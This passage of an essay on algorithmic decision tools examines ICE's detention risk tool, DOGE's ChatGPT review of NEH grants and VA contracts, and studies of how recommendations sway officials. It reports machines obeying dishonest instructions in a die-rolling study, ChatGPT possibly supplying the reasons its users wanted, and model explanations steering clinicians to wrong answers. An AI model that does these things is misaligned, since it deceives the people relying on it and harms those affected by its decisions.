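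Evans and Koulish asked for the data that validated the risk factors and their weights, and for the evidence behind the changes, but received no document containing either. ICE told officers in its guide that the method used "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the released papers didn't explain what these were. ICE may have done tests that the papers don't mention, but nothing in the more than 1,700 pages showed that it had adjusted the scores after finding out who fled or committed a crime.

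This is the clearest case so far of officials changing a model to get the results they wanted. Evans and Koulish could show it because they had obtained successive versions of the rules.

### The removal of release

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes the official explanation that the change would "better align" the agency's processes with an executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. The tool had already stopped recommending bond in 2015, so it could now only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

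Evans and Koulish cite a Reuters report that detention of people with no criminal record tripled afterwards. But ICE was also bringing more low-risk people into custody, so that figure doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, the software caused.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) provides a better estimate. It uses regression discontinuity in time, a method for testing whether an outcome changes abruptly on the day a rule changes. The people ICE assessed just before 5 June should resemble those it assessed just after. If releases fell abruptly on that date, the cause is probably something that changed then rather than a gradual hardening of attitudes.

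Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. The tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases, partly because ICE had cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Officers rejected these recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release people.

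ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. His data also lacked demographic information, so he could not tell whether the changes affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. But the result is strong evidence that the software update as a whole reduced releases.

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, trace New York officers' rejection of the tool's advice to February 2017 and argue that the June change formalised what officers were already doing. This is compatible with Hausman's finding. Some officers wanted to release fewer people before the tool changed, and the new version then reduced releases further across the country.

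### When agreement stops being evidence

Agreement between two judgements is evidence that both are right only if neither simply follows the other. Suppose two assessors independently predict whether people will come to court, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Both are right in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). Since there are only two possible predictions, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 68 per cent of cases and are right in 94 per cent of those (64 ÷ 68).

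Now suppose the second assessor copies the first. They agree in every case but are right in only 80 per cent, which is no better than the first assessor alone.

In 2014 ICE adjusted the tool to match its supervisors' decisions. A later fall in overrides would show that the adjustment had worked, but not that the supervisors' decisions were right. The 2017 results suggest that the tool also influenced officers' decisions. In either case, the tool's recommendation in a file would match a trained person's decision, and a reader could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation that the decision was right. naviHealth's target made a similar comparison unreliable by giving staff a reason to make patients' stays match its forecasts.

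The fitting also removed a useful warning. In 2013, each override recorded a supervisor's disagreement with the score and a reason that someone could investigate. ICE could have tracked what happened to the people its supervisors released and checked how many missed court or committed a crime. If almost none of those with a drug-possession conviction did, that would have supported the original low score. After the change, supervisors could detain such people without recording any disagreement.

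Detention also makes the scores harder to validate. ICE can see whether a released person comes to court, but not whether a detained person would have. When it releases fewer people, it has less evidence about whether its scores are right.

It can make sense to learn from the people who override a tool. ICE's designers acknowledged that the assessment left out several relevant facts, including how long someone had lived in the country lawfully and conditions in their home country. Supervisors needed to consider these. But giving drug possession more points doesn't account for conditions in someone's home country. If supervisors kept overriding the tool because of those conditions, ICE should have added them to the assessment or left the decision to supervisors, and then checked what happened to the people they released.

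### The final decision

ICE says that officers make the final decision. A spokesman, Matthew Bourke, told Vice that the tool could also refer a case to a deportation officer to decide whether to detain or release someone. He said it could still make bond recommendations, but the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained show that it had stopped doing so in 2015. The Intercept (2020) found the same in separate records that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had obtained.

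Hausman found that before June 2017, ICE officers rejected well over half of the software's recommendations to release people but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Judges who receive similar advice about bail reject the two kinds of recommendation at much closer rates. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may be less willing to reject a recommendation to detain because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence.

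The supervisors' review screen showed the risk levels, and they could approve a recommendation without opening the individual factors behind it. A supervisor might therefore approve detention because the person was a "high flight risk" without noticing that the label came from a date of entry. This was a fit-to-model justification, since it described the score correctly but didn't show that the person was likely to flee.

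Immigrants and their lawyers had even less chance of finding the error, because ICE did not give them the tool's summary. ICE also did not give it to the immigration judges who reviewed detention. Detainees had to request that review, often without a lawyer, and could wait weeks in detention for it.

The secrecy also hid a plain legal mistake. ICE had programmed the tool to treat a violation of a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not included it among those grounds. Evans and Koulish think this may have affected thousands of people. When they first asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, replied that it had no relevant records. It took them four years to obtain the rules. A public log of changes to the weights would have let lawyers challenge the scores while ICE was still using them.

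### The Velesaca lawsuit

NYCLU and the legal aid organisation The Bronx Defenders sued ICE in early 2020. According to the court's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, they alleged that ICE's New York field office detained almost everyone it arrested, including people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. The evidence came from ICE's own data, which NYCLU had gone to court to obtain, according to its page about the case, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*.

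A declaration filed by NYCLU (2020) examined people whom the tool had rated low risk for both flight and public safety. From 2013 until 5 June 2017, the New York office detained 465 of 874 such people without bond, or 53 per cent. From then until 2019, it detained 310 of 322, or 96 per cent. Unlike Hausman's study, this analysis compares whole periods, so local policy may explain some of the rise. But these detentions are hard to defend with the tool's assessment of risk, because it had given everyone in this group its lowest rating.

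About a month after the lawsuit began, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The injunction required ICE to assess each person individually (ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*). The plaintiffs later returned to court, alleging that ICE was violating the order by still using the altered tool. They also said that the 2017 changes had led the tool to class longstanding residents as high risks (ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*).

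The two sides announced a settlement in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) described ICE as abandoning a no-release policy. ICE disputed the allegations and said it had never had such a policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The settlement required officers to consider release in every covered case, record their assessment of each person and consider a detainee's finances when setting bond.

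In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce these terms. They said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025). The judge found ICE in "noncompliance". According to Newsday, only 0.8 per cent of cases from the settlement until February 2025 had ended in release and 0.4 per cent in bond. The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the three-year monitoring period by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

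*Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, by The Bronx Defenders, lists terms of the order covering officers' decisions, training and paperwork, but none covering what the software may recommend. It doesn't specify whether ICE has restored the release recommendation or still uses the 2017 rules. If ICE still uses those rules, officers in New York must consider release while using a tool that can never recommend it.

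Restoring the recommendation might increase releases, since removing it helped reduce them, but it would probably not be enough. Officers rejected most such recommendations even when the tool could make them. *Punishing with impunity*, a later law-journal article on the tool, argues that officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above.

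## Language models in the review of US federal grants and contracts

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the Executive Office of the President, used ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. ChatGPT produced both a verdict and a sentence explaining it, whereas ICE's software produced a recommendation and supervisors wrote the reason themselves if they overrode it. In early April the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million.

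Scholarly associations, an authors' group and individual grant holders sued. The lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

### From peer review to a spreadsheet

Expert panels, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review a proposal before the agency's chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could recall only a couple of terminated grants, and those involved people who had broken the terms of their grant.

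In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

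Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to terminate among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable".

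### What ChatGPT was asked

Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and including a brief explanation. A list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, includes another instruction not to write "this initiative" or "this description" (ACLS, 2026).

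ChatGPT received only the short description in the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox didn't read the grant applications or look at project websites either. Fox admitted that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it interpreted the term.

The words "at all" set a very low bar. The agency in the care-place example weighed need against benefit and urgency, whereas Fox's question is more like asking whether a single rating is above zero. A project with a faint connection to DEI gets the same "Yes" as one devoted to it, and scholarly value can't offset that answer. The 120-character limit, about 20 words, also left ChatGPT little room to express doubt.

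### Reasons and the projects they described

One grant was for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. When asked whether the grant related to DEI, ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and ended with "#DEI". The explanation summarizes the project accurately, but only the hashtag connects it to DEI.

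Another project would have put a medical history library's flap books online and kept them interactive. ChatGPT said the project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The project would have included a neglected kind of book, which has nothing to do with including people. The answer sounds relevant only because it shares a word with the name of the criterion.

A third grant supported a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. ChatGPT accurately wrote that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox testified that this made the film DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, disagreed. A fuller description of the film would not have resolved this, because the two men defined DEI differently.

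ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme for veterans and others in West Texas to read war literature. Its reason for the "No" was that the project "focuses on veterans", which was also true of the first. The descriptions differed in other ways, but ethnicity is the most obvious explanation for the different answers.

If Fox always used the prompt that ACLS lists, ChatGPT didn't reliably follow simple instructions. It began its answer about plastics with "This description" and its answer about West Texas with "This initiative", though the prompt banned both phrases.

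### The acting chairman's objections

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. This was a written fit-to-model justification. A "Yes" meant only that ChatGPT had connected a project's description to DEI, not that the project promoted DEI or that the agency should stop funding it.

McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, and he later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. But he could see that some of the reasons were bad, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

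A written reason gave McDonald something to dispute, which a bare score would not have done. This supports the philosophers who want AI systems to give arguments an expert can check. But McDonald, much like Australia's aged care assessors, could recognise a bad result without being able to change it.

The grant holders had no chance to dispute ChatGPT's reasons. DOGE staff wrote a form letter and sent it under McDonald's name. The letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. It also said that the grant failed to comply with its terms, although the terminations were not based on findings that particular recipients had broken those terms. The letter did not mention the claim about DEI, so the historian of plastics could not have answered it.

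The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned the use of AI. McMahon ordered it to produce the missing material, and it handed over about 3,700 more documents. Without that order, the plaintiffs might never have learned that ChatGPT had written the reasons.

ChatGPT's answers may also have mattered less than the spreadsheet suggests. McMahon counted 1,057 terminated grants that had been marked as DEI, a label that could come from the staff ratings or from ChatGPT. The government ended several hundred others without that label. Only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate" as far as possible. A "No" from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant, but when it answered "Yes" it gave DOGE an argument for an outcome DOGE already favoured, much as the 2017 legal advice did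 for Robodebt.

### The government's defence and the ruling

The government said it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders to stop funding DEI and reduce spending, and that a newly elected administration may reconsider what it pays for. It didn't dispute that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection to DEI, but it maintained that McDonald had made the final decisions. It said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the relevant context in the descriptions. It also suggested that any discrimination against particular viewpoints came from ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

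On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, finding constitutional violations and holding that DOGE had acted without legal authority. ChatGPT's role in her reasoning varied across these findings.

| Ground | What the court decided | Role of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free speech: viewpoint | The government ended grants because it thought they expressed views associated with DEI | Its answers were part of the evidence |
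| Free speech: political association | The government ended grants because the Biden administration had awarded them | None |
| Equal protection | The government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants | Its answers were evidence, along with Fox's word list and testimony |
| Legal authority | Congress gave DOGE no power to terminate NEH grants | Not essential, since DOGE would have lacked the power whatever method it used |

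McMahon rejected the attempt to separate the government from ChatGPT's classifications. She treated them as the government's own because DOGE had chosen ChatGPT, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could point to a case in which he had disagreed with a "Yes" from ChatGPT and spared the grant. Fox also testified that he had done nothing to prevent racial discrimination in how ChatGPT interpreted DEI.

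None of these grounds makes using a language model to review grants unlawful in itself. McMahon thought many of the answers absurd, but she did not need to decide which were correct, because a label led to termination whether or not it was right. The plaintiffs also argued that ending grants without considering them individually was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, a law that lets courts examine an agency's reasoning. She did not decide that claim, partly because it was unclear whether her court could hear it. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a model-generated sentence could meet an agency's duty to give reasons.

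McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to end grants, and then supplied them. McMahon was speculating from the poor quality of the answers, many of which could also be explained by the low bar set by "at all". It would take experiments to tell whether ChatGPT's stated reasons reflected how it reached its verdicts.

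The Free Speech Center (2026) reports that McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The government had to withdraw its termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used a language model to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. The evidence in this case is weaker because it comes from press reports and interviews instead of testimony tested in court. Most of it comes from an investigation by ProPublica, which obtained the tool's code and prompts.

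An executive order of February 2025 gave the Department of Veterans Affairs 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no background in government or health care, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the opening instructions. The model was instructed to describe who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited, and to treat contracts for medical record systems and for health-care IT "directly supporting patient care" as not munchable.

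Lavingia gave his model more guidance than Fox gave ChatGPT, but it still had to infer from a contract's text what was essential. According to ProPublica, the contracts that the model labelled "munchable" and the VA later cancelled included one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to improve cancer treatment, one to analyse blood samples for research, and one to measure and improve nursing care. ProPublica also found that some of Lavingia's instructions conflicted with one another.

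The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA had cancelled some 600 when GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described the investigation. These totals don't show how many contracts the VA cancelled because of the tool. GIJN also notes that the tool sometimes grossly inflated a contract's value. This could mislead a reviewer about how much a cancellation would save. Anyone with the correct contract records should be able to catch that error easily, but it is much harder to check whether a service is essential. Truthout, which republished ProPublica's report, traces at least some of the errors to the older OpenAI models available through the VA.

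Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review". He said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that others decided what to cancel. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said in a comment quoted in ProPublica's report on lawmakers' questions.

If he is right, a person considered every cancellation, but we still don't know how carefully. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Truthout's copy of the report says staff had little time to argue for keeping a contract, and one recalled having only a few hours. An internal email sent before Lavingia's analysis had limited their responses to 255 characters. An employee can hardly explain in a sentence or two why a hospital needs a contract, particularly to a reader who doesn't know the work.

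### A prompt compared with a points table

Fox used two methods, and his list of "Detection Codes" was easier to inspect than ChatGPT. The list was a crude formal model that flagged a description if it contained a listed word. Anyone can read it in a minute and see that it singles out projects about gay people and Native Americans. The plaintiffs had to work backwards from ChatGPT's answers to find out what it classified as DEI.

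Anyone who writes a points table has to decide what earns points and how many. ICE had to write down that a drink-driving charge was worth 7 points, which gave critics a specific number to challenge, but Fox could apply the term "DEI" to more than a thousand projects without deciding what it meant. A language model can also connect almost any text to a broad label, even when the text contains none of the words that a word search would flag. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of that period.

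The form of the answer also affects how justified a decision looks. A score of 6.2 against 5.8 obviously comes from a formula, and it shows that the result was close. A sentence about a particular project can look as though someone has read the application and thought about it. ChatGPT's answers also didn't show how strong each case was. The plastics history and the Colfax documentary each got a "Yes" and a sentence, though the plastics history had no evident connection to DEI, while it was at least debatable whether the term covered the documentary.

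ChatGPT also had no table of weights that an investigator could obtain, as Evans and Koulish obtained ICE's. A language model contains a vast number of internal values, but none of them is simply the number of points for scholarly merit or ethnicity. An investigator can instead change the input and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could delete "Chinese American" from the veterans' description and run the prompt again to test whether those words produced the "Yes". They would need the same version of the model, and would have to repeat the test because a model can give different answers to the same question.

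Fox's spreadsheet allowed a rougher version of this test because it kept the model's answers beside the grant descriptions. The plaintiffs could compare many files, as defenders of justifiability recommend, but only during a lawsuit, after the grants had ended.

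## How recommendations and stated reasons change what people decide

The court record on the humanities grants shows what ChatGPT answered and which grants the government ended, but not how many of them it would have kept without those answers. To measure how a recommendation affects decisions, researchers have to compare people who receive it with similar people who don't. Several have done so, some with judges in real courts and others with volunteers in experiments.

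Officials may follow a tool's recommendation for different reasons, and the case file can look the same in each case. An official may defer to the tool because they think it is more likely to be right than they are. They may use it as cover because they expect less blame for following it, even if they privately think it is wrong. Or the tool's explanation may persuade them to change their mind.

### Deference to algorithms and to experts

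Automation bias is hard to test because someone who follows a machine's bad advice might have followed the same advice from a colleague. Two researchers in the Netherlands therefore gave 605 people a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants were more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

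The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following advice that agrees with what one already believes and ignoring advice that doesn't. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

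The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. They ran this test shortly after a national scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last, and it may not hold in countries without such a scandal.

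These experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically defer more to a machine than to an expert. But everyone in them received advice, so they don't show how people would have decided without it. Decisions could still change a great deal when an agency gives a tool to officials who previously had no advice.

Selective adherence would also be hard to find in an agency's files. An official who follows the tool's unfavorable recommendations for minority applicants but overrides them for others can give a plausible reason in each case.

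### Cover for lenient bail decisions

In Kentucky, a judge decides within about a day of an arrest whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. A court employee describes the case by phone to the judge, who decides in a few minutes. Kentucky has used a points table to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The version introduced in March 2011 estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and classed a score of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

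In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It didn't change how the table calculated risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to study the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of the prediction behind it. She compared about 131,000 initial bail decisions from before and after the change. Bail without money became about 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31 per cent. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

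The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which some judges might not have heard before, so the prediction could explain part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she found that the recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more likely for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Their low risk would have been obvious without a label, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for them.

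Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In her model, a judge who releases someone is blamed if that person misses court or commits a crime. A judge who demands money is worse off if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. But if the defendant pays and then misses court or commits a crime, the judge isn't blamed, because the judge was strict. The judge chooses the option that they expect to leave them better off.

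In an invented example, money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which counts as a loss of 1 unit to the judge. The expected loss from jailing is therefore 0.5. If released, the defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court or being rearrested.

| | Blame if a released defendant misbehaves | Expected cost of lenient bail | Expected cost of money bail | Judge's choice |
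| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Money bail |
| Lenient bail recommended | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Lenient bail |

The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both rows. Only the blame has changed, because the judge can now point to the legislature's recommendation after a bad outcome.

The court data record judges' decisions but not their motives, so this explanation is an inference. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. In a later abstract, Albright says more broadly that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", a phrase that could cover more than blame.

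The cover that a recommendation gives judges can therefore support lenient decisions too. Intentionally or not, the legislature used it to push judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90 per cent of defendants qualified for the recommendation, though judges had been granting lenient bail to only about a third. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. A judge who says "the defendant was moderate risk, so release was recommended" is combining a prediction from the points table with a policy set by the legislature.

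A recommendation can protect officials from blame when they follow it, but a recommendation to detain also makes leniency riskier for the official who grants it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges in competitive partisan elections. It found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Trust in the algorithm alone would not explain this timing, which suggests that the judges wanted to avoid blame. The extra detention seems to have brought little benefit, since the number of defendants who missed court or committed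 crimes before trial changed little.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score meant to help divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff, whom the tool recommended for diversion, with similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

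The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it. Judges gave lighter sentences to people with low scores and harsher ones to people with high scores, which left the overall incarceration rate unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The study measures how far judges followed the tool, but they may have done so out of deference, to protect themselves from blame, or both.

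Many of the judges' departures from the recommendations involved young offenders. Young offenders tend to have high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The score made young offenders 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points.

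The tool was designed to predict reoffending, not to measure blame. A judge who spared a 19-year-old with a high score might have understood the prediction but overridden it because it left out blame. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that is an improvement depends on what sentencing is for, which can't be determined from a risk score.

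Other departures are harder to defend. Judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiment, although the judges may also have known things about the defendants that the researchers didn't. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities across the state, but disparities increased in the courts where it appeared to have the most influence.

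Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only recommend longer sentences for people at higher risk. Offenders just above a cutoff got longer sentences than those just below it, but average sentences for sex offenders fell. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have acted as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. They also consider whether the scores convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than expected, but the tool only ranked offenders and gave no probabilities of reoffending.

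There is evidence against giving judges more freedom to depart from scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. This supports the view of Meehl's successors that people too often treat a case as an exception to the model. But some judges did do better than the algorithm, and a blanket ban on overrides would also prevent their good decisions.

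A 2018 brief by Stevenson and Doleac for the American Constitution Society reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This seems to conflict with the large effect Albright found in Kentucky. The difference may be partly because she measured whether judges required money bail, not how many people were in jail. Dropping bail for a defendant who would have paid it doesn't reduce the number of people in jail. Her sample also left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

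### Delegating a dishonest task

A person who gives instructions to a machine may also feel less responsible for what it does. Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants privately rolled a die ten times and reported the results. They earned one US cent for each point they claimed, so an honest participant could expect about 35 cents and one who always claimed a six would get 60.

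The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or have a machine report for them. Some of those who used a machine had to specify what number it should report for each possible roll, so to lie, they had to write something equivalent to "if I roll a two, say six". Others trained the machine by choosing example reports, and a final group set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

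About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported for themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75 per cent were honest if they gave it explicit rules, and under 20 per cent if they gave it a general goal. Choosing training examples also led to more cheating than writing rules. People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly specifying the lie. An early abstract, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, says the effects held whether participants chose to delegate or had to.

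These studies measured what people ask a machine to do, so they are relevant to how a tool might give cover to the person who commissions it. A manager might hesitate to tell a clerk to charge a particular student for a debt she doesn't owe, but can tell a supplier to build a model that "finds more savings" without naming anyone who will lose money.

Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people didn't always request more cheating from machines. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Replacing office clerks with software would therefore remove some of the people who might refuse such instructions, even if managers' intentions were no worse than before.

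Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave badly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour in a game where a group faces a shared risk. It also cites an earlier experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. People's behaviour seems to depend on both what they are dealing with and what the task rewards.

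In another experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that people could escape blame for a bad outcome more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If that is generally true, officials have a reason to prefer a tool even when a colleague would do the job equally well. But whether delegators escape blame depends on who is judging them. The neurology resident at Stanford, for example, blamed the people who had made the algorithm.

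### Explanations that change correct answers

A risk level alone can help someone defend a decision, but it offers little argument for it. Language models produce fluent explanations as well as answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how these explanations affect medical judgements. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered a question, read a model's analysis of it, and could then change their answer. The study included 939 of these trials and eight models.

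Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 per cent before they read the analysis to 57.5 per cent afterwards. The table shows how often each model answered correctly, and the share of all its trials in which a participant changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. SFT and DPO are two successive training stages of Tülu 3, a model built from the smallest Llama.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
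| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

Every model helped participants more often than it harmed them. On average, participants changed from a wrong answer to a right one in about 17 per cent of trials and from right to wrong in 2.8 per cent. The study averaged fewer than 120 trials per model, so a harm rate of 2.4 per cent is only two or three changed answers, too few to reliably rank the stronger models by the harm they do.

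In one case, a participant had correctly ignored earwax because the patient reported hearing well. The model's analysis suggested that the earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant switched to a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues call the broader problem rhetorical misalignment, meaning that the way a model presents information leads people to worse decisions than the information itself would justify. An accurate statement can still make a minor possibility seem more important than it is.

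The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than about the effect of advice in general. No group received the same facts in neutral language, and no group answered a second time without help, so some people may have changed their answers because of new facts or because they had thought again. The most common pattern in participants' written reasons was trust in the model as an authority, which is closer to deference than to persuasion. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in 58.9 per cent of the cases they classified.

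In a simulation designed to isolate the effect of wording, each model described the same set of medical facts. Another language model then played two readers, one instructed to reason by probability and the other to show common human biases. With Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions, the probabilistic reader was right 80.1 per cent of the time and the biased reader 74.0 per cent. With GPT-5.1's descriptions, the figures were 92.3 and 91.9 per cent. This suggests that weaker models' wording can mislead a biased reader, but because a language model played both readers, the result doesn't show how much the same wording would mislead a doctor.

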